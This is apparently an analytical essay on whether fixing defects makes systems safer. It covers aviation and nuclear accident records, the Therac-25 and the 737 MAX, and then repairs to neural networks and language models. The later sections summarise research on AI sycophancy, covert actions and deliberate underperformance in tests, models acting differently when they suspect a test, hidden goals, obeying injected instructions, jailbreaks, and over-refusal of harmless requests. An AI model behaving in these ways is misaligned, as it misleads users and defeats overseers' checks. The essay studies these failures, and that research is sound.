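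Dulac and colleagues think the high-reliability researchers chose the wrong systems to refute Perrow. Air traffic control is loosely coupled, and so is an aircraft carrier in peacetime, when crews can delay or divert aircraft. By La Porte's own account, people in these organisations know almost everything technical about their work, which was never true of the space shuttle. Safety was also nearly the only goal of these organisations. Perrow reports that Scott Sagan compared both theories with accidents and near misses in America's nuclear weapons system and found the high-reliability theory inadequate.

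The criticism seems right, but air traffic control is loosely coupled because people made it so. If engineers and managers can change the properties that Perrow blames for accidents, a broad enough repair can remove more than one harmful combination. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the two theories as complementary.

### What counts as a defect

An engineer who shares Bishop's view would say that the car with mismatched speeds did have a defect, because nobody had written a requirement that it detect obstacles at every speed. Bishop counts mistakes in the specification as defects. Bloomfield and Rushby count design oversights as faults, and they say that when working components combine to cause an accident, the requirements those components met may be faulty. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a commentary on an aviation example, adds that the interface between two parts can count as a part. With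 definitions like these, an engineer can attribute most system accidents to a defect.

Some of the disagreement is about which accidents the term "system accident" covers. Bloomfield and Rushby list Chernobyl and Challenger among system failures, a type they credit Perrow with identifying. Perrow says that neither was a system accident, because people made large and avoidable mistakes.

But if a defect is defined broadly, as anything whose correction would have prevented the accident, every accident comes from a defect by definition, and nobody can count defects beforehand. Perrow describes a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia that government inspectors declared very safe. Soon afterwards it released toxic gas, and the inspectors returned and called the plant an accident waiting to happen. Bishop's ceiling of N × p_acc / p_fix still holds if N includes missing requirements and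 weak controls, but it has little practical use if N could be two or 133.

The two sides also disagree about how many harmful combinations a system contains, how often these cause near misses before they cause accidents, and whether repairs add new ones. These are factual questions that measurements could in principle settle, however "defect" is defined.

Reason's cycle also raises the question of whether repairs last. A corrected line of code stays correct until someone changes it, but a management control can weaken again. Suppose a company's controls develop one new dangerous gap every five years, and half of all failures lead to a fix. If people close gaps only after failures, it takes an average of two failures every five years in the long run to keep the number of gaps steady. Failures then keep accumulating for as long as the company operates, and it can lower their rate only by learning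 more from each failure, preventing new gaps or finding them before anything goes wrong.

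## What accident records show

If repair works as Bishop describes, an industry that has corrected its failures for decades should have fewer accidents even as it grows. If Perrow is right, some accidents should persist no matter what engineers repair. Commercial aviation is a good place to start because it has counted both accidents and flights since the jet age began.

### Airline accidents since 1959

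Commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five in 1969, according to Boeing data cited by the Flight Safety Foundation. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) gives a rate of 0.09 for 2025, or about one fatal accident per 11 million flights.

Rates for single years vary widely, so longer periods are a better guide. In Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), the fatal accident rate for 2016–2025 is 60% lower than for the decade before. Jets had 31 fatal accidents in the later decade, about half as many as in the earlier one, although departures rose by 22%. IATA (2026), the main trade association for airlines, also counts turboprops. The rate it reports fell by 38%, from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

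This is hard to reconcile with the idea that repairs add defects as fast as they remove them, at least in aviation. The returns have diminished. The rate fell by more than 30 per million departures in the 1960s and by roughly 0.2 between the last two decades, though the later drop was still a large one, at 60%. Jets have now roughly reached the level at which Amalberti expects the usual methods to stop working, so the next few decades will test his argument better than the last few did.

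### New aircraft or repaired ones

The fall in accidents does not show how much fixing defects contributed, because airlines also bought new aircraft, trained pilots differently and flew under better traffic control.

Airbus sorts jets into four generations. The third, from 1980, brought electronic cockpit displays and better navigation. The fourth, from 1988, uses computers to keep the aircraft within safe flight limits. Over the ten years to 2025, third-generation jets had 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights, and fourth-generation jets had 0.04. The fourth generation made 59% of the flights in 2025. Applying each generation's rate to its share of flights gives about 0.08 for the whole fleet, compared with 0.14 if every flight had used a third-generation jet. By this estimate, fourth-generation jets have lowered the current rate by about two-fifths.

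Airbus has an interest in this comparison, since its aircraft made 79% of the fourth-generation flights. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the aircraft from any advantage their operators have in training or maintenance. Both manufacturers leave out Air India flight 171, a fourth-generation Boeing 787 that crashed in June 2025, because the cause of the crash was still undetermined. Including it would probably add less than 0.01 to the fourth-generation rate.

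The figures for particular types of accident are more persuasive. Pilots lose control in flight 91% less often in fourth-generation jets than in third-generation ones, and the flight limits are meant to prevent this. Third-generation jets, which introduced navigation displays and terrain warnings, crash into terrain 87% less often than second-generation ones. A general improvement in training would not obviously have reduced each type of accident so much between those particular generations.

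However, some of the new technology was a response to accidents. American regulators made ground-proximity warnings compulsory after an airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia in 1974. No study appears to measure how much of the fall in accidents came from corrections to existing aircraft, new designs, training or traffic control. Their effects may not be cleanly separable, because a single crash investigation can lead to changes in all four.

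Boeing's figures for successive versions of the 737 show that a new design can improve safety or reduce it. They cover each version's whole life up to 2025. A "hull loss" is an aircraft damaged beyond economic repair.

| Version of the 737 | Hull losses | Hull losses with deaths | Hull losses per million departures | With deaths, per million departures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| -100 and -200 | 103 | 51 | 1.76 | 0.87 |
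| -300 to -500 | 68 | 21 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| -600 to -900 | 23 | 11 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| MAX | 2 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The table slightly overstates how much safer the newer versions are, because the older ones did more of their flying when navigation and training were weaker. Even so, the MAX has a worse record than the version it replaced. Two accidents are too few to estimate its accident rate precisely, but both came from the same new software, despite half a century of experience with earlier 737s.

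### Near misses that airlines learn from

Fatal accidents are now so rare that airlines have to learn mainly from near misses. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) tested whether American airlines learn from them, using data from 1990 to 2007. It used fixed-effects Poisson regressions, which suit counts of rare events and compare each airline with its own record at other times. Lasting differences between careful and careless airlines therefore cannot produce the result.

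Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. According to *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, Georgetown University's press release about the study, airlines learn from a near miss only if it fits a category they already recognise and people know that events in that category have caused accidents before.

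The release gives the example of Southwest Airlines flight 1455, which landed too steeply and too fast at Burbank, California, in March 2000. It went through a metal fence at the end of the runway and stopped near a petrol station. Pilots had used this kind of approach before without trouble, so it had come to seem normal.

Some of the improvement after accidents could be chance, since more ordinary periods tend to follow unusually bad ones. But chance would not easily explain why one kind of near miss led to improvement and another did not. A better alternative explanation is that events that look harmless often are harmless, so there is less to learn from them, although the Burbank landing shows that this is not always true.

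This result matters for Bishop's ceiling on accidents because, if every near miss from a defect looks harmless, the chance of fixing that defect (p_fix) is close to zero until somebody gets hurt.

Near-miss counts are also hard to interpret. In one month, equipment at four American airports recorded 40 occasions when aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision on the ground. Atlanta had 21 of them, Kennedy in New York eight, Minneapolis six and Memphis five, but Atlanta also had by far the most traffic. Per 100,000 interactions between aircraft, Memphis had about 30 such events, Minneapolis nine, Atlanta eight and Kennedy five. The release says that near collisions were 31% more frequent at Atlanta than at Minneapolis, which doesn't follow from these figures and may rest on another measure of traffic. Madsen and colleagues ask whether a high rate would mean that an airport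 is dangerous or that its staff are good at handling aircraft close together. No aircraft collided at any of the four airports, so the counts can't show which explanation is right.

### Scoring near misses at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calculates how close each event came to damaging a reactor core, rather than relying on whether it looks alarming. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces the idea to a review group that in 1978 recommended making more use of operating records to assess risk. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an inquiry reached a similar conclusion, and the programme followed.

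Analysts score two kinds of event. If plant staff discover that equipment has not been working, analysts estimate how much the failure raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. If a disruption occurs, such as a loss of power from the grid, they estimate the probability that core damage would follow, given whatever else was broken at the time. An event generally counts as a precursor if the estimate is at least one in a million. NRC's web page *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* gives thresholds of one in 10,000 for an "important" precursor and one in 1,000 for a "significant" one.

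NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. Changes to the screening criteria over the years and a drop in the number of operating reactors since the 1990s may partly explain the low total. The analysts found no significant trend within the decade. A constant underlying rate would produce an apparent trend at least as strong as the observed one about 60% of the time.

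NRC takes the absence of any significant rise as a sign that the plants' risk management and its own oversight are working. This inference is weak because 74 events over ten years are too few to detect moderate changes. If the true rate had fallen by 30% between the first and second halves of the decade, or risen by a similar amount, a simple comparison of the two halves would probably have missed it. NRC did find a borderline significant fall at boiling-water reactors (p = 0.05), but it tested nine groups of precursors, and with that many tests one such result could easily be due to chance.

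Counting precursors can also mislead because some are much more serious than others. Two of the 74, both losses of grid power, account for about 65% of the total calculated risk. If repairs had prevented half of the other 72, the total would have fallen by only about a sixth.

Precursors that involve emergency diesel generators have become more frequent, with 16 in the latest three years, which equals the highest number in the programme's history. The increase is not statistically significant, and a single failed generator at the Susquehanna plant counts twice, once for each reactor. These generators supply power when the grid fails, so in Bishop's terms their failures raise p_acc. NRC also identified inadequate procedures and ineffective corrective action programmes as the most likely causes of inspection findings that added substantially to the risk of an event. Plants use corrective action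 programmes to find and fix defects, so in at least some of these events the repair process had already failed.

Like any risk model, the scores cover only accident sequences that somebody has thought of. The NRC reports finding no new ways for components to fail during the decade. That is reassuring, but an interaction of the kind that worries Perrow could get a low score until it caused an accident.

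### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. At least three of them died as a result. Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed what happened in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). The maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had dropped some of the hardware interlocks that protected patients on earlier models and relied on software instead.

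After the first overdose, at a hospital in Marietta, Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could have caused the injury, and AECL said it could not. Bishop's argument assumes that engineers have some chance of fixing the defect after every dangerous failure, but here they had none because they did not believe the failure had happened.

The second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, did lead to a repair. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the failure, but they suspected a switch that told the computer the position of a turntable. The turntable moved different equipment into the beam, and a powerful beam with the wrong equipment in place could be lethal. The engineers changed the switch mechanism and the software that read it. AECL then claimed that the new design was at least five orders of magnitude safer, while conceding it could not be certain of the cause.

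AECL's claim that the machines had become 100,000 times safer depended on a correct diagnosis, which the company did not have. Even a perfect repair of the switch would have lowered only the risk from the switch. Two patients received overdoses before the repair and four more after it. If the claim had been true, even one more overdose would have been very unlikely.

A modified machine in Yakima, Washington, injured the next patient in December 1985, and AECL again replied that the machine could not be responsible. In March 1986, another overdosed a man in Tyler, Texas, and displayed only the message "Malfunction 54". AECL's engineers tested the machine and found nothing wrong, so the hospital put it back into use. Within days it overdosed a second man in the same way. The hospital's decision broke the assumption that a system stays out of service until engineers have dealt with the defect.

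The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the machine's operator worked out that the failure depended on typing speed. If an operator chose the wrong type of beam and corrected the entry within a few seconds, the screen showed the new setting, but part of the machine kept the old one. AECL told hospitals to disable the key operators used to move back and edit entries while it prepared a permanent correction.

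Then, in January 1987, the Yakima machine gave another patient a fatal overdose. The cause was a different defect, so repairing the editing defect could not have prevented it. The program increased a counter each time it ran a set-up routine, and it checked the turntable only if the counter was above zero. The counter could hold 256 values, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check.

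The Therac-25 is poor evidence that repairs introduce new failures, because both software defects seem to have been in the machine from the start. It is much better evidence that p_fix can be tiny when the only people able to correct a defect doubt that anything is wrong.

The Therac-25 case also shows that a good safety record can mislead. The older Therac-20 had the same editing defect, but its hardware interlocks cut off the beam, and users noticed only an occasional blown fuse. It was safe because p_acc was low, so its record was little evidence of how many defects the code contained. AECL reused much of the code in the Therac-25 but removed the interlocks. The company's eventual corrections added independent hardware interlocks, which also protect patients against software defects that nobody has found.

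### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had made a program called MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS worked as its designers had specified, and Bloomfield and Rushby class the crash as a system failure, like Three Mile Island. They also say that no accident in a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check the software against its safety requirements, and that in every case investigators traced the cause to the requirements themselves or to the analysis behind them. If so, most of the dangerous defects left in airliners are in the requirements or that analysis, where defects are hardest to count in advance.

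Within ten days of the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to switch off the system that MCAS was using to move the tail. In December 2018, it estimated that unless the software was corrected, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, assuming 4,800 aircraft and about 45 years. A committee of the US House of Representatives made the estimate public a year later. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, which was due within months. On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first crash, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in the same way, killing 157 people.

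Fifteen crashes is an alarming total, but it implied a small risk in the short term, when fewer than 400 of the aircraft were in service. If the 15 crashes were spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft flying for 45 years, the chance of a crash among 400 aircraft in 132 days would be about 1%, or 2% if each aircraft flew for only half of the 45 years. Either the FAA was very unlucky or its estimate was much too low.

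The estimate was probably too low, most likely because p_acc was set too low. The FAA assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly when MCAS activated wrongly. There were three known failures of this kind before the grounding. The first was on the Lion Air aircraft the evening before it crashed, and the crew recovered with help from an extra pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. The other two led to the crashes. If only one crew in 100 failed to respond correctly, the chance of two or more crashes in three such failures would be about 1 in 3,400.

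That evening flight was the near miss Bishop's argument relies on. The crew reported some of the symptoms, mechanics worked on the aircraft overnight, and it took off again in the morning with the defect still there. Nobody had recognised how dangerous the event was, the same weakness Madsen and colleagues found in airlines' records.

Boeing and the FAA knew soon after the first crash that MCAS was involved, so the remaining problem was the delay before the fix. In Bishop's flight-equipment example, a few extra failures before the fix did little harm. When two out of three failures are fatal, each one during the delay is likely to be a disaster. Grounding the fleet in November 2018 would have prevented the second crash at any plausible value of p_fix.

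The repair seems to have worked. The aircraft stayed on the ground in the United States for 20 months. The new software compares two sensors and no longer pushes the nose down repeatedly. Boeing's figures imply about 7.4 million MAX departures by the end of 2025, with no hull losses since the two crashes. Probably fewer than a million of those departures came before the grounding. If the risk per flight had never changed, there would have been less than a 2% chance of both crashes falling in the first million departures. Pilots also received new training, so the software may not explain all of the improvement. The repair dealt only with MCAS, and in January 2024 a panel blew out of another MAX in flight because its bolts were missing.

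### What successful industries have in common

Engineers were able to correct the defects in the Therac-25 and the 737 MAX once they understood them and had to act. Aviation's better cases differed in the conditions the engineers worked in.

Airlines and nuclear operators have to report serious incidents, but in 1985 American hospitals had no such duty to the medical regulator. AECL also told the hospital in Tyler that it knew of no earlier overdoses. Each hospital therefore treated its own accident as the first.

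*Independent investigation* matters because makers have reasons to doubt that their product is at fault. It is hard to show its effect in aviation statistics, though. IATA found that states had completed only 63% of the accident reports they owed for 2019–2023. The regional figures are uneven:

| Region | Accident reports completed, 2019–2023 | Accidents per million flights, 2021–2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
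| Commonwealth of Independent States | 81% | 2.26 |
| North America | 78% | 1.33 |
| Europe | 75% | 1.11 |
| Asia-Pacific | 68% | 0.99 |
| North Asia | 67% | 0.18 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 67% | 1.01 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 60% | 2.02 |
| Africa | 19% | 9.37 |

Africa has the fewest completed reports and by far the most accidents, but the other seven regions show no clear pattern. The region with the best completion rate has the second-worst accident rate. The table doesn't support the idea that a region becomes safe by finishing its own reports. Investigations could still be useful, because airlines can learn from reports written in other regions, and an airline based in one region may crash in another.

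Outside checks are more clearly associated with fewer accidents. Airlines on the register of IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. Well-run airlines may be more willing to undergo an audit, which could explain some of this gap.

*Mandatory fixes* are also associated with good safety records, provided that the order deals with the defect. The FDA declared the Therac-25 defective in May 1986 and demanded a plan of correction, but the machines kept treating patients, and another patient died. The FAA's first order on the Boeing 737 MAX changed the instructions for pilots but not the software.

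Stable designs give repairs time to accumulate. The 737 versions before the MAX flew for decades with few fundamental changes, and most American reactors are even older. When a maker changes the design, as AECL did by removing interlocks, experience with the old version may no longer apply.

These conditions usually occur together, in wealthy industries with strict regulators, so accident records can't show how much each contributes. Those industries also keep good records, so the best-documented industries are a favourable sample. A London School of Economics review of Carl Macrae's book *Close Calls* credits aviation with rules that encourage people to report errors and with investigators skilled at interpreting brief departures from normal practice. Few other fields have both. According to *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care*, heavy workloads and fear discourage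 medical staff from reporting, and staff leave near misses unreported more often than events that harmed someone. A hospital that repairs only what its staff report will therefore miss many chances to learn before anyone is harmed. The Therac-25 might have gone on injuring patients for longer if a physicist in Tyler had accepted the manufacturer's assurance that nothing was wrong.

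## Whether a learned model's failure can be removed

Engineers eventually traced the Therac-25 overdoses to particular routines in its program, and the 737 MAX crashes to software that relied on a single sensor. Suppose the braking program in the hypothetical cars is instead a neural network trained on labelled video. It misses the same trailer on the same unlit road, but it contains no rule about road signs that engineers could correct.

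A network of this kind turns camera images into a decision through many layers of arithmetic. Training software sets the numbers the network multiplies by, called its *weights*. The software runs the network on an example, measures the error in the output, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this many times. The weights that help the network recognise trailers also help it recognise lorries, bridges and clouds. Changing them to correct the output for one image therefore changes the output for many others, usually slightly but occasionally by enough to matter.

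Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, calls the flaws in a trained model *insufficiencies*, which stay hidden until certain inputs reveal them. They may come from gaps in the training data, the design of the network, or changes in the world since training. He adds that training data replaces a detailed specification, so engineers often have no complete written requirement to check the model against.

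Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for AI with guaranteed safety speculative because engineers understand so little of how such networks work. Their judgement is about proving that faults are absent, and a maker might still be able to make failures much rarer without that proof.

### What engineers can change

| Repair | What it changes | What it can disturb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining from scratch with more data | Every weight | Anything the old model did |
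| Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) | Existing weights, or a small set added to them | Behaviour that depends on the same weights |
| Editing weights | A few layers, by a calculated amount, to change a particular answer | Related answers, and eventually the whole model if edits pile up |
| Adding a filter | Which inputs or outputs get through | Correct outputs that the filter blocks |
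| Rolling back | Restores the previous weights | Every improvement made since |

A filter has the most predictable side effects. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) adds one to a model that answers questions about images. The filter can only pass an answer or replace it with a refusal, so the worst it can do is block a correct answer. To limit how often that happens, its designers set the threshold for refusing using images held back from training. A braking program cannot refuse as harmlessly, because braking whenever the network is unsure would endanger the traffic behind.

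### What counts as one defect

The trailer failure occurs with trailers within some range of angles, distances and light levels, and perhaps with a few billboards. One engineer might call this a single defect, and another might count a separate defect for every angle. In a conventional program, engineers can usually tell which count is right by reading the code, but they can't tell by reading a network's weights.

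Burton defines the failure rate as the total probability of the inputs on which the model breaks its safety requirements. This avoids counting separate defects, because the total is the same however those inputs are grouped. He warns that nobody can fully describe the distribution of inputs a car will meet, so any measured rate is an approximation.

In Bishop's ceiling of N × p_acc / p_fix, N has to be the number of separate successful repairs needed to clear all the failures. The whole region counts as one defect if retraining on one trailer teaches the network to see every trailer, but it may count as a million if the network learns only that trailer from that angle. So N depends on how far each repair generalises as well as on the model. With a million defects, the N/(et) limit on the failure rate after a billion miles is one failure every 2,700 miles, which is too loose to be useful.

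Alternatively, we can assume that each repair removes the same share g of the remaining failure rate. A rate that starts at λ₀ then falls to λ₀(1 − g)ᵏ after k repairs. Suppose the cars start with ten dangerous failures per million miles, and engineers make one repair after each failure.

| Share of the remaining rate removed by each repair (g) | Failures in the first 100 million miles | Failures in the first billion miles |
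| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1% | about 240 | about 460 |
| 10% | about 45 | about 67 |
| 50% | about 10 | about 13 |
| 90% | about 4 | about 5 |

The lifetime total has no ceiling here, because part of the region always remains. But when each repair generalises well, the total grows so slowly that this hardly matters. Assuming a constant g is probably optimistic, since the failures that survive many repairs may be the hardest to remove.

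Side effects change the result more than the missing ceiling does. If every repair also adds new failures at a rate s, the total rate stops falling at about s/g. With g at 50% and s at 0.1 per million miles, the fleet keeps having 0.2 failures per million miles, however many more repairs are made. Experiments on learned models rarely report g or s directly, but tests on new variants of a failure give some idea of g, and tests on everything else some idea of s.

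### What an update breaks

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) introduced the term *negative flip* in *Positive-Congruent Training*, a paper on image classifiers, for a case that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. They compared two copies of the same network, trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights. Both copies classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, but their results differed on 10.4%. If half of those differences went each way, replacing one copy with the other would introduce errors on about 5.2% of the images and correct errors on as many.

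Replacing AlexNet, a network from 2012, with a far more accurate one still introduced new errors. About 3% of images were negative flips, which AlexNet had classified correctly and the new network got wrong.

Yan and colleagues reduced the problem with *focal distillation*, which penalises the new model for departing from the old model's outputs, especially where the old model was right. In one experiment, plain retraining caused negative flips on 6.44% of images, and focal distillation cut this to 2.35% with almost no change in accuracy. A simpler method, giving extra weight to examples the old model got right, helped only slightly in that experiment and raised the rate of negative flips from 7.77% to 11.07% on a second set of images. Yan and colleagues note that copying the old model would eliminate negative flips but would also leave all its errors in place.

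Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, say that negative flips are most likely when an update adds new categories, and that the flips sometimes affect cases the old model classified with high confidence. A carmaker that added a "parked trailer" category in response to the near miss would be making such an update.

The newest measurements come from *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026), which examined five updates within families of open language models with seven to nine billion weights. Sheng and Lu counted flips as a share of the questions the old version had answered correctly, so their percentages are not comparable with those of Yan and colleagues.

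| Test | Change in accuracy over the five updates (percentage points) | Formerly correct answers that became wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice, many subjects) | −0.6 to +14.2 | 24.7% to 29.3% |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29.4% to 47.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 to +35.6 | 2.6% to 23.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5.2% to 55.2% |
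| HumanEval (programming) | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10.4% to 25.4% |
| MBPP (programming) | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10.1% to 14.0% |

The update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 raised the MMLU-Pro score by 2.1 points. It corrected about 430 of 3,000 answers but made 365 previously correct answers wrong.

Some of these flips must be luck, because Sheng and Lu took one answer per question, and a model that guesses will get some questions right once and wrong the next time. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each model the same 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. Between the same two Qwen models, 306 questions reliably improved and 254 reliably got worse. The median change among them was nine answers out of ten, which is far too large to come from guessing. Cacioli reports that the 254 is within the range that randomly swapping the labels "old" and "new" would produce. But swapping labels appears to scramble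 only the direction of each change, so it tests whether gains outnumber losses and cannot show that the losses were noise.

Single answers can be misleading about what a model update changed. In a Llama update, Cacioli found that a quarter of the changes seen in single answers were not reliable, and that 42% of the reliable changes did not show up in single answers.

Engineers would benefit from knowing which cases an update was likely to break. Sheng and Lu found that flips on multiple-choice questions occurred mostly where the old model had been unsure, but the pattern was weaker in mathematics and weaker still in programming. No single warning sign worked for every task and update. They also sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In three examples chosen afterwards, the better warning sign caught between 29% and 40% of the flips, but only one example showed a clear net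 gain in accuracy.

These models are small by 2026 standards and were tested on exams, and a new release changes far more than a repair aimed at one failure does. So the percentages are a poor estimate of s for a careful repair. They are still a strong reason not to treat a better average score as proof that a new version is safe wherever the old one was.

### Narrow training and repeated edits

A narrow change in the training data can change a model's behaviour broadly, so changing less of the model is not necessarily safer. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant inserted security holes without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to programming about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared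 when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a class.

The researchers introduced a fault on purpose, so this does not show that repairs do similar harm. But the two sets of examples contained much the same code, and few engineers would have predicted that the user's stated reason would matter so much.

A repair can also overcorrect. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes abandoning a right answer because the user objects from correcting a wrong answer because the user supplies evidence. In both cases the model changes its answer after the user disagrees, so training that rewards it for standing firm may reduce both. Someone who tested only for the first would conclude that the repair had worked.

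Editing weights directly is the closest equivalent to correcting a line of code. An editing method calculates a small change to a few layers that should alter one fact, such as who runs a company. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that methods with reported success rates of about 96% succeeded only 38.5% of the time under realistic conditions. Earlier tests had fed the model the correct words as it generated each answer, so an early mistake could not spoil the rest. When Yang and Sun's team applied edits one after another, as someone maintaining a product would, the methods failed badly by 1,000 edits. A developer who patched each reported error this way could ruin the model within a few months.

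### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive plans. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, which weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery.

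The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback worked because the failure was new and the old weights still existed. OpenAI did not need to diagnose the failure, and it already knew how the old version behaved with hundreds of millions of users. The rollback did not remove all sycophancy, because earlier models were also somewhat sycophantic. A rollback cannot remove a failure that has been present since the first version, as the trailer failure has.

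### Training against covert behaviour

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tried to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. No earlier version of the models was free of this failure. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, gave two OpenAI models written principles against such behaviour and trained them to reason about those principles before acting.

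They then tested the models on 26 evaluations unlike the training examples, with more than 180 settings. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. If those figures carried over to ordinary use, this one repair would have removed about 97% of the failures.

However, the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Further experiments gave causal evidence that a model acts covertly less often when it believes it is being tested than when it does not. The study therefore could not rule out that recognising the tests explained part of the improvement.

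Suppose the training changed only how often o3 recognised a test, and o3 never acted covertly when it did. To bring the measured rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, the trained model would have to recognise at least 97% of the tests. Recognition is therefore unlikely to explain the whole fall, unless the model nearly always recognised a test and often did so without writing it down. It could still easily explain enough of the fall to matter. If the true rate outside tests had dropped only to 4%, the training would still be worthwhile, but it would leave ten times as many covert actions as the tests suggest.

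The researchers also trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and then applied the repair. The model mostly stopped pursuing the goal, but further probing still found misbehaviour.

### Automated repair of ten failures

The best evidence that targeted training works is Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The study used AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to repair ten known failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one processor and shared their scores. They could not see the test questions or copy behaviour from a stronger model.

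The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closed, averaged over three to five benchmarks. A method got no credit if any benchmark failed to improve. For all ten failures, the agents raised this score, and the top-scoring methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

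Chen and colleagues then tested the repairs with Petri, a tool in which one AI system invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another scores the worst moment in each conversation from 1 (best) to 10. They chose a method for this test by its score on the unseen benchmark, so Petri was the only test not used to choose it. The repaired models did better on almost every failure, but by very different amounts. In three-turn conversations, the score for obeying hidden instructions fell from 8.7 to 2.1. The score for deception fell from 7.5 to about 5.7, less than a third of the way to 1. On the benchmarks the agents were working on, the best method for deception had closed 82% of the gap.

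Using several benchmarks was essential. When agents worked on only one benchmark for hidden instructions, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so the model got worse on the second. Three larger trials on *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful, had similar results. In the terms used above, g was high for the benchmark and close to zero for the failure.

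Chen and colleagues required each unseen benchmark to involve the same mechanism as the ones the agents worked on, so even a successful repair may not work on a different mechanism. They say, for example, that a repair for a model that lies under pressure need not work for one that lies because it was told to. "Deception" therefore covers at least two defects, and nobody knows how many more there are.

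### What the automated repairs cost

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. All ten final methods passed, but the instruction-following score fell in every case, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. With only 200 test prompts, the check could not reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. A single fall could be due to chance, but a fall in all ten cases suggests a real loss of ability. Chen and colleagues say that their check rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged.

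They also tested whether repairing one failure made another worse. For a week each, 12 agents worked on two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion weights, and tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The average Petri score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 in the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 in the larger. Of the 340 versions of the smaller model that they scored, 116 improved on all ten behaviours. Small setbacks were common, but only two versions got significantly worse on any behaviour. This is good evidence against the idea that repairing one failure of a model must cause another.

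Many versions also refused too many harmless requests, which accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections. The highest-scoring version of the 32-billion-weight model was rejected for this reason. It scored 48.0, compared with 21.6 for the best version that passed every check. Without the over-refusal check, the agents would have reported more than twice the improvement and delivered a less useful model.

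In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 using about 2,400 training examples. The repaired model scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full training. This makes it less likely that the main results apply only to small models, though the early version had already received some safety training.

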